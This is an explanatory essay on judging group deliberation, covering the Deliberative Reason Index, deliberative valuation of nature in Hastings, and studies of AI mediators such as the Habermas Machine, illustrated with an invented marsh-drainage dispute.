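| | Ellen | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statements* | | | |
| The marsh keeps the lower streets dry. | 1 | 2 | 4 |
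| Nobody should push floodwater onto the neighbours. | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Farm families need the income. | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The bitterns are worth protecting. | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The town should spend as little as possible. | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| *Options* | | | |
| Keep the marsh as it is. | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Turn the marsh and the fields around it into a bird reserve. | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Drain half of it. | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drain all of it. | 4 | 2 | 3 |

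Ellen and Tom have nearly the same reasons but want very different things. Tom worries about flooding, yet his two favourite options both involve draining. Perhaps his best customers are farmers and he has always taken their side. During the discussion, he realises that draining would cause flooding. He keeps his ranking of the statements but changes his ranking of the options, putting keeping the marsh first, then draining half of it, then the bird reserve, and draining all of it last. Ellen and Ruth don't change their rankings.

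| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on options before | Gap before | Agreement on options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen and Tom | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ellen and Ruth | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Tom and Ruth | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.7 to about 0.17, so the index rises from −0.4 to about 0.67. Ellen and Ruth were consistent from the start because they disagree about both the reasons and the options. The index rises even though Ruth would still rather drain half the marsh and she and Tom now agree less about what to do than before.

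### What happened in real forums?

A change of mind like Tom's seems to have happened at a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. Its twelve members considered whether to close the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest, cover it with bitumen, or choose something in between. Before they met, the index was −0.07, close to what random answers would produce. Many of their reasons already overlapped, but political campaigns had divided people over the road itself. After four days, the index was 0.49.

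This was an unusually large change. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they examined. It fell in the other three, including the Australian Citizens' Parliament, where it dropped from 0.14 to 0.02. On average, taking part was associated with an increase of 0.11 in a participant's individual score.

People might have become more consistent just by thinking about the subject or answering the questionnaire twice. To check for this, a study in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group that filled in the questionnaires but didn't deliberate. The control group's index fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Of the two groups that did deliberate, one was briefed on how to discuss things, and its index rose from 0.34 to 0.53. The other worked out its own rules first and also received mindfulness training, and its index rose from 0.43 to 0.67. Across the forums, this sort of group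 building had the strongest association with higher scores.

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 participants. The index rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, which is a large increase. It rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. The changes in the other seven were small enough to be due to chance.

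They then looked for combinations of conditions associated with good or poor results. Ordinary citizens tended to improve when they had plenty of time and group building, didn't vote and had little direct influence on the decision. They also tended to improve when they had a lot of influence over a simple issue, such as a bridge. Results were weak when people with a stake in the issue had a lot of influence, and when a short discussion without group building or much influence ended in a vote. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned participants into partisans defending fixed positions.

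This is awkward for the river authority, whose panels have to answer a question that matters to some of their members. But only two of the 22 forums consisted of stakeholders, and none combined voting with strong group building. Veri and Niemeyer say they can't tell what that combination would do, so a panel that has prepared well may be able to vote without harm.

The samples are also incomplete. Only 387 of the 722 people in the original 19 forums gave usable answers to both questionnaires. In the Australian Citizens' Parliament, 52 of 152 did. If people who felt ignored were less likely to fill in the second questionnaire, the results would look better than they should. With small groups, a change can also easily be due to chance. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) therefore include a test in *deliberr*, their free software for calculating the index. The test estimates how often chance alone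 would produce as close a match between reasons and options.

The index can also differ from a score based on speeches. In a 2026 paper, Flechtner analysed 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated subjects taken from citizens' assemblies. The agents scored about as well as people on the usual measures of speech, but their index rose only slightly, and mainly on the less ethically contested subjects. A group can therefore exchange polite and well-justified speeches without its members' reasons and choices coming much closer together.

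### Could people become consistent for a bad reason?

Social pressure might raise the index without any reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that people who merely conform would agree about the options without agreeing about the considerations, which would lower the index. Participants also answer in private, so they gain nothing by pretending.

That works well for people who say yes to avoid trouble, but less well for those who take the majority's view as evidence, because they may adopt its reasons along with its conclusion. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that conforming on both reasons and conclusions would raise the index. But they found that pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and options became more consistent, which conformity wouldn't explain.

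A more serious problem is that a group can reason consistently from something false. Suppose the river authority falsifies the gauge records to exaggerate the risk of flooding. The members of a panel believe the records, agree that dry streets matter most and rank keeping the marsh first. Their index could be a perfect 1. If they discovered the deception, some might become less sure that dry streets matter most but keep the same ranking of options out of habit, and the index would fall.

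Niemeyer and colleagues also consider the worry that participants may unconsciously adopt the experts' way of seeing an issue. They think an expert's framing would have to be extremely comprehensive and persuasive to have this effect on a group with diverse views, and they found no sign that it explained their results. They add that forums usually hear advocates from several sides. This is a reasonable defence of forums that do hear several sides, but a weak one if all the advocates rely on the same doctored records.

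The list of statements can also distort the result. Researchers usually compile it from interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work. In his 2025 thesis, Flechtner used a language model to draft statements for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs from a large collection of news articles. This could bring in views that a few interviews would miss. But if newspapers have never written about damp in a handful of cottages, neither method is likely to find it unless somebody talks to the tenants.

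### Can any of these measures separate a consensus from a compromise?

Webler's criteria alone can't tell a reasoned consensus from a compromise, because people can bargain fairly and with good information. The Discourse Quality Index may even give a bargain the better score. Steenbergen and colleagues treat consensus as the aim but accept that it is often out of reach, so the index's category for constructive politics gives the highest mark to proposals that would reconcile the two sides. One of their examples is a British MP who wanted to ban hunting with dogs but offered an exemption to help sheep farmers in Wales. An offer of compensation to panel B's farmers could get the same mark, while a panel A member who holds firm because the flood records support her would get a zero.

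The Deliberative Reason Index comes closest, because it compares agreement about what to do with agreement about why. A reasoned consensus would put most pairs of people in the top right-hand corner of the graph, where they agree about both. Niemeyer and colleagues call perfect agreement on both a rational consensus, although they don't think groups should aim for it.

The overall score isn't enough to tell a reasoned consensus from a bargain. Suppose panel B's farmers accept the compensation but privately still rank draining the marsh first. They disagree with the birdwatchers about both reasons and options, so the index may be high even though the panel agreed by bargaining. If the payment is generous enough that the farmers rank "keep the marsh and pay us" first, they agree with the birdwatchers about the options but not the reasons, and the index falls. The index can therefore be higher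 when the farmers are less satisfied with the bargain.

Panel D would also get a low score, because its members agree about the marsh for different reasons. So the index can't distinguish them from farmers who have been bought off, and a researcher would still have to ask what each side would want if the other weren't there.

Panel C is a more hopeful case, at least if the tenants trust the questionnaire to be private. Suppose the researchers have never heard of the damp, so none of their statements mentions it. The tenants agree with the others about flooding, farms and birds, but privately rank draining first. Each tenant is then out of line with ten of the other eleven members, and the two get the panel's lowest individual scores. A careful researcher would ask them, in confidence, whether the questionnaire had left something out, rather than conclude that they had reasoned badly.

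## How have the conditions been used to value nature?

So far, the river authority has asked its panels what should happen to the wetland. Environmental economists often ask what such a place is worth in pounds, so that a government can compare its value with the cost of a road or a pumping station. Since the 1990s, some of them have had groups discuss the question before anyone gives a figure, and a few have drawn on Habermas's ideas about how the discussion should be run.

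### Why not ask people one by one?

Researchers usually value nature with surveys. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes one change, such as saving a marsh, and asks each person the most they would pay for it. In a choice experiment, people choose between several packages, each with a price. If 300 surveyed residents would pay an average of £20 a year and the town has 2,500 households, the researcher reports that the marsh is worth £50,000 a year.

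*What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?* (Bunse, Rendon and Luque, 2015) collects criticisms of such surveys. Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, from flood protection to a pleasant view. Some economists who accept the method's basic assumptions point out that people often name much the same sum for a little nature as for a lot, so someone who offers £20 for one marsh may offer £20 for ten. They add that people have little time or information, and may not have had a stable opinion before the researcher asked. Other critics deny that one number can combine the values of a farmer's living, a landscape and a species, or object that the surveys ignore fairness and future generations.

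The marsh is also a public good. If it keeps the lower streets dry, it does so for everybody there, and nobody can buy extra protection. The town has to decide together whether to keep it, but the researcher asks each resident alone what she would pay, as if she were shopping, and then adds up the answers. Those answers depend on what people can afford as well as what they care about. A villa owner who offers £500 counts a hundred times as much as a tenant who offers £5, even if the tenant would miss the money more.

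### Wilson and Howarth's proposal

Wilson and Howarth (2002), in *Discourse-based valuation of ecosystem services: establishing fair outcomes through group deliberation*, proposed that groups should work out the value of ecosystem services together. They took from Habermas the idea that people can justify a result by reaching it in a free and equal discussion. Bartkowski, in *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness*, places their work among proposals that seek a common payment by mutual consent rather than add up individual offers.

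In such a group, the villa owner can't make the marsh more valuable just by offering more money. She has to explain to the tenant why the town should spend £50,000 a year on it, and he can answer that the money would do more good fixing damp walls.

This makes the outcome fair only if both of Habermas's conditions are met. Symmetry would let the tenant question the flood model, propose another figure and ask why the group is using money at all. Reciprocity would let him name a low figure even if his landlord wants a high one. A group that secured only symmetry could fail in the same way as panel C when it sets a value in pounds.

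A group that met both conditions might still reach an unfair result. Its members could agree on £50,000 a year without discussing who pays, and raising it through a flat charge of £20 per household would be hardest on the poorest.

### What are the groups asked?

Economists call all these methods deliberative monetary valuation, but the groups answer quite different questions. In the market stall, which Macmillan and colleagues introduced in 2002, five to twelve people meet twice. They hear about a project and how they would pay for it, discuss it, and keep a diary of their thoughts between the meetings. Each person then writes down in confidence what they would pay. In a value jury, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 1995, randomly chosen citizens recommend the option, or the payment for environmental damage, that they think best serves society as a whole.

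The main questions are these.

| | Example | How the researcher gets a total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual willingness to pay | "What is the most you would pay each year to keep the marsh?" | Multiplies the average by the number of households |
| Fair price | "What would it be fair to ask each household to pay?" | Multiplies the average by the number of households |
| Social willingness to pay | "How much should the town spend each year to keep the marsh?" | Takes the figure the group agrees on |

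One person can give three different answers. Tom, the shopkeeper, might pay £5 himself, think it fair to ask each household for £15 (£37,500 in all), and want the town to spend £60,000 because a flood would also wreck its roads.

People can answer the first question without agreeing, so nobody has to pretend to agree with anyone else's figure. Researchers still ask it. Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, used an online survey to assess what people would pay for the cultural services of the Fanjing Mountain reserve in south-western China. The third question requires a common answer, which brings back the pressures that affected panel F.

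Alex Lo and Clive Spash sorted the methods by purpose. In preference economisation, discussion helps each person work out what something is worth to her. In preference moralisation, the group brings out its members' principles and looks for what would be right for society. Lo and Spash proposed a third, discourse-based approach, in which people may offer any kind of reason and nobody fixes the form of the outcome in advance. Kenter, Reed and Fazey (2016) call this preference democratisation in *The Deliberative Value Formation model*.

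Each of the three would treat the reed-cutter, who refuses to price the marsh, differently. Under the first, analysts typically drop people like him from the sample as "protest votes". Under the second, he can argue that draining the marsh would be a betrayal, and the group can take that into account in its valuation. Under the third, he can also try to persuade the group not to name a sum. Only the third fully respects Habermas's demand that people be free to challenge the terms of the question.

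Few researchers have used the conditions to value nature. Bunse and colleagues reviewed 29 studies and found that researchers who had run groups mostly wanted better conventional figures, while those writing theory hoped for more democratic and equitable ones. They also found that researchers had no theory for interpreting the sums produced. That is a serious gap for a government that wants to include Tom's £60,000 in the same calculation as the price of concrete.

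### Three workshops in Hastings

In *Deliberative Democratic Monetary Valuation to implement the Ecosystem Approach* (2016), Orchard-Webb, Kenter and colleagues asked a group for a social payment and then judged the process against Habermas's ideas. They wanted to value what people get from inshore fishing and the sea in Hastings, a town on the south-east coast of England with an old fishing fleet that launches from the beach. They worked with the town's Fisheries Local Action Group.

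The participants included three people from the fishing sector, four residents of the old town and two people from the borough council. Tourism, education, students, a sea angling club and a residents' association from the new town each had one representative. Some people represented more than one of these groups. The same participants met for three workshops of three hours each.

In the first, they scored the benefits they got from the sea. The town's identity as a place scored highest, averaging 92 out of 100, and they differed least about it. They also marked which principles and life goals mattered most to them, told stories about the sea, and drew up ten goals for Hastings, from lower unemployment to conserving biodiversity.

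In the second, the researchers presented four visions of the town in 2030. The group discussed them on a walk along the beach, then drew diagrams of how things like fish stocks, incomes and wellbeing affect one another. Members also scored the ten goals, individually at the start of the day and together at the end. The score for resilience to climate change rose from an individual average of 60 to a group score of 100, and the score for a well-educated population rose from 80 to 100. The vision called Green Hastings came out best overall.

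In the third, they imagined that the town had a grant for sustainable development. Three working groups, one for the environment, one for culture, and one for social and economic matters, proposed costed measures. The whole group then compared the proposals, ranked them and negotiated a single budget.

| Measure | Grant money (£ million) | Expected from other funders (£ million) | Marks for importance |
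|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour arm and sea defences | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Eco-housing and refurbishment | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| Lifelong learning and cultural education | 3 | – | 4 |
| Cinque Port heritage and museums | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sports centre and swimming pool | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Support for employers | 4 | – | 2 |
| Seafront structures | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Community education fund | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Castle | 2 | 4 | 0 |
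| Work-based training | 2 | – | 0 |
| Neighbourhood planning | 1 | – | 0 |

The £45 million in grant money shouldn't be reported as the value Hastings places on its sea, because the participants were dividing an imaginary grant and the total doesn't show what they would give up. The way they divided the money doesn't show what they found most important either. The sports centre got twice as much money as the harbour arm but only a quarter as many marks, no doubt partly because pools are expensive and the group expected others to pay for most of the harbour work. The participants had asked for the marks because they found a budget too limited a way to express what mattered to them.

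None of the eleven measures is mainly about protecting marine life. Orchard-Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the group gave little thought to marine ecology, which they link to how few of its members had conservation interests or expertise. When people discuss freely, they can move away from what the researchers wanted to value. Steering the group back to the sea would have produced a more useful figure for its value, but would have made the discussion less free.

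### How well did Hastings meet Habermas's conditions?

Orchard-Webb and colleagues used five criteria: whether participants gave one another reasons, whether the discussion included different kinds of knowledge and ethical principles, whether it led to a plan that people could act on, whether it was open and led by the participants, and whether participants made sense of one another's views.

The researchers thought the workshops did particularly well on the first condition. Participants began by speaking up for their own interests but came to care about issues such as youth unemployment, and they tried to balance the budget fairly between different beneficiaries. The group did less well at leading its own discussion. Although it rejected or changed parts of the money exercises, the researchers had designed the workshops and write that they "coerced" participants into budget trade-offs.

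These criteria cover much of the symmetry condition but leave out Benhabib's reciprocity condition. Orchard-Webb and colleagues use "reciprocity" to mean mutual understanding. As with Webler's criteria, a group could meet all five without anyone asking who depends on whom. The Fisheries Local Action Group helped choose the themes and the range of participants, and groups of this kind distribute public money to fishing communities. An assessor using Habermas's early list would want to know whether any participants hoped to receive some of that money.

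Orchard-Webb and colleagues looked for power differences within the discussion and found them. Community leaders who were used to policy meetings often led the analytical exercises. When a participant with less technical expertise asked about the harm that economic growth can do, nobody denied the participant's points, but more experienced members answered that a local group couldn't influence such things, and the group dropped the question. A shortage of time made this worse, because these more pragmatic members wanted to finish the exercises.

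The pragmatists may have been right about what Hastings can influence. But the objection is still relevant to whether to spend £4 million supporting employers, and the group could have recorded it there. It has little relevance to the harbour arm. Participants also said that people further inland, in the poorer parts of the new town, would have named different values. That casts more doubt on the choice between museums and housing than on the need for sea defences.

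The jump in the score for climate resilience is harder to judge. The group had spent the day tracing how the town's problems were connected, so its members may well have learned something, but they may also have followed whoever spoke most confidently. A private ballot afterwards, like panel F's, would at least have shown whether they stood by the group's scores.

Orchard-Webb and colleagues conclude that no workshop can fully implement Habermas's principles, and that organisers should treat them as a standard for judging a workshop instead of a procedure to follow. This is much the same modest use that remained defensible after the objections to the ideal speech situation.

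### Does discussion find values or form them?

Economists talk about "eliciting" values, which suggests that the values are already there. In conventional theory, each person has preferences that the researcher can't see, and the sum of money they state reveals those preferences imperfectly. Kenter and colleagues argue that people often have no complete valuation of complicated and unfamiliar things until they have discussed them. They developed their account as part of a project that included 29 workshops across the UK.

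They distinguish three things that people call values. Transcendental values are principles and life goals, such as honesty or security, that apply in many situations. Contextual values are opinions about how important a particular thing is. Value indicators are the sums, scores or rankings that express those opinions. Discussion, on their account, helps people get from the first to the last. For Ellen, who lives in the lower streets, it might go like this:

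1. She has always cared about fairness but has never connected it with a marsh. Another member's story about a flooded neighbour makes the connection.
2. The gauge records change what she believes draining would do.
3. She comes to think that the town is responsible for preventing the flood, and that it can.
4. She concludes that the town ought to keep the marsh, which now matters a good deal to her.
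5. She names a sum, or helps the group agree on one.

The beliefs that link people's principles to the values they state matter as much as the principles. Someone who loves wildlife may offer no money to save a species because she doesn't think it is in danger, or because she thinks somebody else should pay. A researcher would be wrong to record her zero as indifference.

Kenter and colleagues list nine factors that influence the process, including who is in the group, how long it meets, what new information it gets and who has power in it. One of the nine, facilitation, affects all the others. The possible results include better understanding and more concern for the common good, but also people becoming more fixed in their views or saying what they think others want to hear. The researchers call one kind of false agreement a "dysfunctional consensus", in which people express shared values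 they don't hold in order to be accepted.

If Ellen had no opinion about the marsh before the discussion, her value may fall between one she already held and one the group created. She worked out what her concern for fairness implied once she knew about the floods, much as most people would have to work out 17 times 24, an answer they haven't memorized but can't choose either. "Eliciting" seems a reasonable word for that, as long as the information was true and she would endorse the same steps if she went through them again. It's a poor word if an equally good discussion with a different facilitator would have led her to a very different amount.

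Kenter and colleagues compare two British studies of payments for nature conservation. In the study with fairly superficial discussion, participants felt that the sums they gave reflected their true values. In the study with in-depth discussion, most felt that they couldn't identify their values without considering ethics and wider policy with other people, and they proposed a democratic debate instead. People weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of discussion, so other differences may have contributed to the results. In a third study, people offered less for nature after discussing how it compared with their other priorities. An offer is more meaningful when people have considered their other expenses, such as heating, but whoever chooses the comparisons has some control over the amount.

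A recent result also counts against a single hidden valuation. *Assessing individual and social values of cultural services of a protected area* (2025), which used online deliberation, found that participants gave significantly higher values when they answered as potential tour guides than when they answered as visitors. The study links this to differences in, for example, the substitutes available and people's prior rights to the services. This makes sense, since a visitor can go to another mountain but a guide may lose her job. A defender of the conventional theory can say that each role has its own true value, but then a researcher who asks for "the" value of the place has to choose a role. Habermas had a third role in mind, that of someone looking for what everybody affected could accept.

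If discussion forms values, researchers can't check the sum people give afterwards against one they had before. Kenter and colleagues say researchers need criteria for judging whether the discussion was legitimate, and that these depend on what one thinks values are. For a conventional economist, people need balanced information and freedom from pressure, and signs of success could include their confidence in their answers, their satisfaction and how much they learned. In a more democratic view, the process should also come close to communication without coercion. Confidence and satisfaction are weak evidence by themselves, as panel C showed.

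A more demanding check would run several groups from the same town, with different facilitators and no contact between them. If they value the marsh at £45,000, £50,000 and £55,000, they are probably reasoning their way to those figures. If the values are £5,000, £50,000 and £200,000, each figure depends more on the group than on the town. The groups shouldn't all rely on the same engineer, because that engineer's advice could be what makes their figures agree.

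### Is an agreed sum just a bargain?

Reasons can convince people to keep a marsh, but it is hard to imagine a reason for valuing it at £50,000 that wouldn't support £47,000 equally well. People who start with different numbers have to compromise to settle on one, as buyers and sellers do. Orchard-Webb and colleagues call the last stage in Hastings a negotiation. Howarth and Wilson's *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation* (2006) bases its account of how groups combine values by consent partly on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people share the gains from working together.

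A standard model from that field, John Nash's, shows why this is worrying. Suppose residents of the lower streets want the town to spend a lot on the marsh and farmers want it to spend little. If the talks fail, the county will provide £20,000, so the residents won't accept less. The farmers would rather let the talks fail than agree to more than £60,000. In Nash's solution, the two sides choose the sum *S*, in thousands of pounds, that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

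(*S* − 20) × (60 − *S*)

The product is largest when *S* is 40. Suppose the county withdraws its offer, so the residents would get nothing without a deal. The product becomes *S* × (60 − *S*), and they settle on 30. The agreed value of the marsh has fallen by £10,000 a year, although it holds as much water as before and nobody has offered a new argument. In both discussions, everyone could have been polite and had equal turns to speak.

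Defenders can reply that people often judge amounts together without bargaining. Jurors who award damages have to name a figure, but they may all be trying to judge what the injury deserves. If they all think that anything from £40,000 to £60,000 would be reasonable, none of them gives anything up by settling on £50,000. Courts in the United States distinguish between judging an amount together and simply averaging. A judge there can set aside a "quotient verdict", in which jurors agreed beforehand to accept the average of their figures.

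The Hastings group also did more than trade. Its members tested measures against agreed goals and looked for ones that served several purposes. The harbour arm would protect the town from the sea, shelter the fishing fleet and help tourism, so people with different concerns could all recognise one another's reasons for wanting it. The end of the list looks more like a budget with something in it for everyone, because the castle, the training programme and neighbourhood planning got £5 million between them but no marks for importance. Participants may just have had few marks to give out, though.

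Even if a sum is a compromise, people may be able to justify it, but it would be a mistake to publish it as what the community thinks the marsh is worth.

The river authority could tell a reasoned consensus from a compromise by privately asking each member, before anyone proposes a figure, for the lowest and highest sums they could defend to the others. Suppose Ellen says £40,000 to £80,000, Tom £30,000 to £60,000 and Ruth £35,000 to £50,000. All three ranges include £40,000 to £50,000, so if they agree on £45,000, each of them can honestly call it reasonable. If Ruth's range had been £5,000 to £15,000 and she hadn't changed it after the discussion, the same £45,000 would be a compromise. People may misstate their ranges to influence the result, so the authority should also ask for reasons and be suspicious of any range that changes when the county changes its offer.

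## Can AI systems that draft group statements find real agreement?

It can be harder for a group to agree on a paragraph than on a sum, because each person may want to change a different word. Whoever writes the first draft also has some control over the result. Researchers have begun using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write that draft.

The best-known of these systems is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built mainly at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Habermas because they read him as saying that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

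### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system works as a caucus mediator, someone who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another. In the experiments, groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, using between 10 and 200 words.
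2. A language model uses the opinions to write sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several statements to show the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and their rankings decide which one goes forward.
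6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system writes revised statements that take the critiques into account. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. In this invented example, five residents rank three statements about the marsh, with 1 as the best.

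| | Ellen | The reed-cutter | Tom | Ruth | Mr Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the marsh, because draining it would flood the lower streets." | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| "Manage the marsh responsibly and respect everyone's needs." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Drain the marsh, because farm families need the income." | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The vague statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only Tom likes it best. If Tom swapped his first two choices, the statement about keeping the marsh would win by three to two, although Ruth and Mr Price like it least. So the voting rule can select either an empty statement or the majority's opinion. Whether the group gets anything better depends on the content of the candidate statements and on whether the critiques improve them.

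### What happened when people used it?

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, but its most quoted result comes from only 439 of them, in 75 groups. In each group, the researchers randomly chose one member to be the human mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

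This comparison had no critique round, and the mediators were amateurs, so it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, though participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

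In later experiments with the critique round, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have liked whatever they saw last, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't read the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, so their objections had evidently made a difference.

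The researchers also asked people their opinions privately before and after, and calculated how far each group agreed. If three members of a group support a proposal and two oppose it, the group's agreement is 60 minus 40, or 20 points. If one opponent changes sides, it rises to 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if one person had changed sides in one group out of five. In the first of three sets of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

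Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. This is surprising if reasons are what convince people, since these people had read all the original reasons. A good summary may have helped the other groups see how the reasons fitted together. But people who receive a text as their group's statement also learn where the group stands, and Franzen and Mader's experiment showed how much that alone can sway people. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people the same text and telling them that one member wrote it.

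### What happened to minority views?

About 77 per cent of the discussions began with a divided group. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority gained supporters in 20 to 26 per cent.

The revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one.

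*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this influence holds only on average. One town's birdwatchers could get twice their share while another town's tenants get nothing. The paper asks what rule a system should follow instead. An older idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, the proportional veto, would let a coalition of, say, 30 per cent of the participants rule out roughly the 30 per cent of possible statements it likes least. This rule would protect Ruth and Mr Price from the worst result, but it would do little for two tenants in a town of thousands.

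The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions about Brexit didn't change.

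All the groups had the same mediator, as if several wetland panels had relied on the same engineer, so we can't safely infer that they were separately finding the same good reasons. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved in a direction that the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link. That gives some reassurance about a slant towards "agree" or "disagree", but the check wouldn't detect a false claim that made both sides' arguments worse, and the assembly also heard no experts.

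### Equal turns without replies

By the standard of Habermas's four equal chances, the system does well at letting everyone speak. On panel E, the cleaner would have had as much time as the surveyor, and nobody could have interrupted her. But participants in the experiments couldn't continue after one round of critiques, and they didn't choose the questions. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed any they thought might provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that a group could use the machine to discuss its own questions.

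Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical about AI. If sceptics don't take part, an AI system can find agreement only among everyone else.

The system does worst at giving participants a chance to challenge claims. The builder on panel A could write down his doubt about the flood story, and it might appear in the next draft as a note that some residents question the risk, but nobody would have to go through the river-gauge records with him. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if the participants are ill-informed, the group statement may be too.

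Writing in private makes it easier to be open. Panel C's tenants could have described the damp without their landlord watching, and if the draft mentioned it, the other ten members would have heard about it. Sharoff suggests that language models could also help people turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. This would spare the tenant with the coughing son the extra work that Young thought unfair, but the panel would then hear the model's version of the story, which might leave out the son.

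Privacy doesn't make the tenants equal to their landlord, though, and he might still guess who had mentioned the damp.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in South Korea in which 96 people formed groups of three seniors and one junior. In one version, an AI system posted its own counterarguments. The juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, apparently because they were no longer alone in disagreeing. In another, the system reworded objections that the junior had submitted privately and mixed them with its own to hide who had written them. The juniors took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors tended to discount messages they thought came from an AI, so the juniors felt ignored even when the system passed on their own objections.

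This makes it harder to recommend anonymous relays for panel C. If the landlord thinks a machine made up the objection about damp, he has no reason to answer the tenants. The chair could help by confirming that the objection came from a resident, but that would give the landlord a reason to wonder which one.

### Do people who endorse a statement share its reasons?

The number of people who endorse a draft doesn't show what kind of agreement they have. Suppose everyone endorses this one: "We should keep the marsh, because it protects the lower streets, shelters the bitterns and is part of the town's history." Ellen may have said yes because of the streets, a birdwatcher because of the bitterns and the reed-cutter because of the history. If they reject each other's reasons, they have panel D's kind of agreement, although the draft reads like panel A's. If the draft ends with "and the town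 should compensate the farmers", it may contain a bargain too.

The participants' own reports suggest that persuasion was only part of what happened. In 60.3 per cent of cases, they said their view hadn't changed, and in 30.1 per cent that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6 per cent of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. These figures must overlap, so in at least 26.9 per cent of cases, people who said they hadn't changed their minds preferred the group's text to their own. Perhaps the machine's wording was a clearer version of what they already thought, or perhaps the statement was broad enough for them to read their own view into it.

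Critics argue that the machine doesn't support deliberation as Habermas understood it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whom it includes morally and what idea of rationality it assumes. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly to presenting technology as the solution to democracy's problems.

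Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed case. For Habermas, people who argue must be open to agreement, but a discussion can end without agreement, and people can reopen whatever they decide. But Palomo Hernández says the machine only works if it produces an agreement. Participants supply opinions and rate texts, but never have to justify anything to one another. He thinks this treats their preferences as raw material to process, when deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

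He is right that an exchange of reasons is missing. His claim that the machine must produce agreement is too strong, because the machine can write a statement that reports a disagreement, and people can give any statement a low rating. His complaint that the machine's idea of fairness is utilitarian applies better to a 2022 predecessor, which could choose the statement with the highest average predicted approval. The later system uses ranked votes, though ranked votes create the problems with majorities and vague wording shown in the marsh example.

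Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, defend the approach partly by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" would count, and so might a meta-consensus. They see the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. They would also supplement the machine with better information and other forms of discussion.

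This answers the objection that the machine must force people into one opinion. But it also means that finding common ground isn't the same as finding a reasoned consensus. A river authority that reports a highly rated draft as "what residents have concluded" would claim more than the system's designers do.

In the 2026 defence, Tessler and colleagues also emphasise scale. A thousand residents could form 100 groups of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the statements within each cluster of ten groups, then across the ten clusters. Tessler and colleagues think residents could check the statements at each stage. Residents would need to, because two tenants' objection could appear in their groups' statements and disappear at the next stage. The researchers also worry that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short,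 bland statements.

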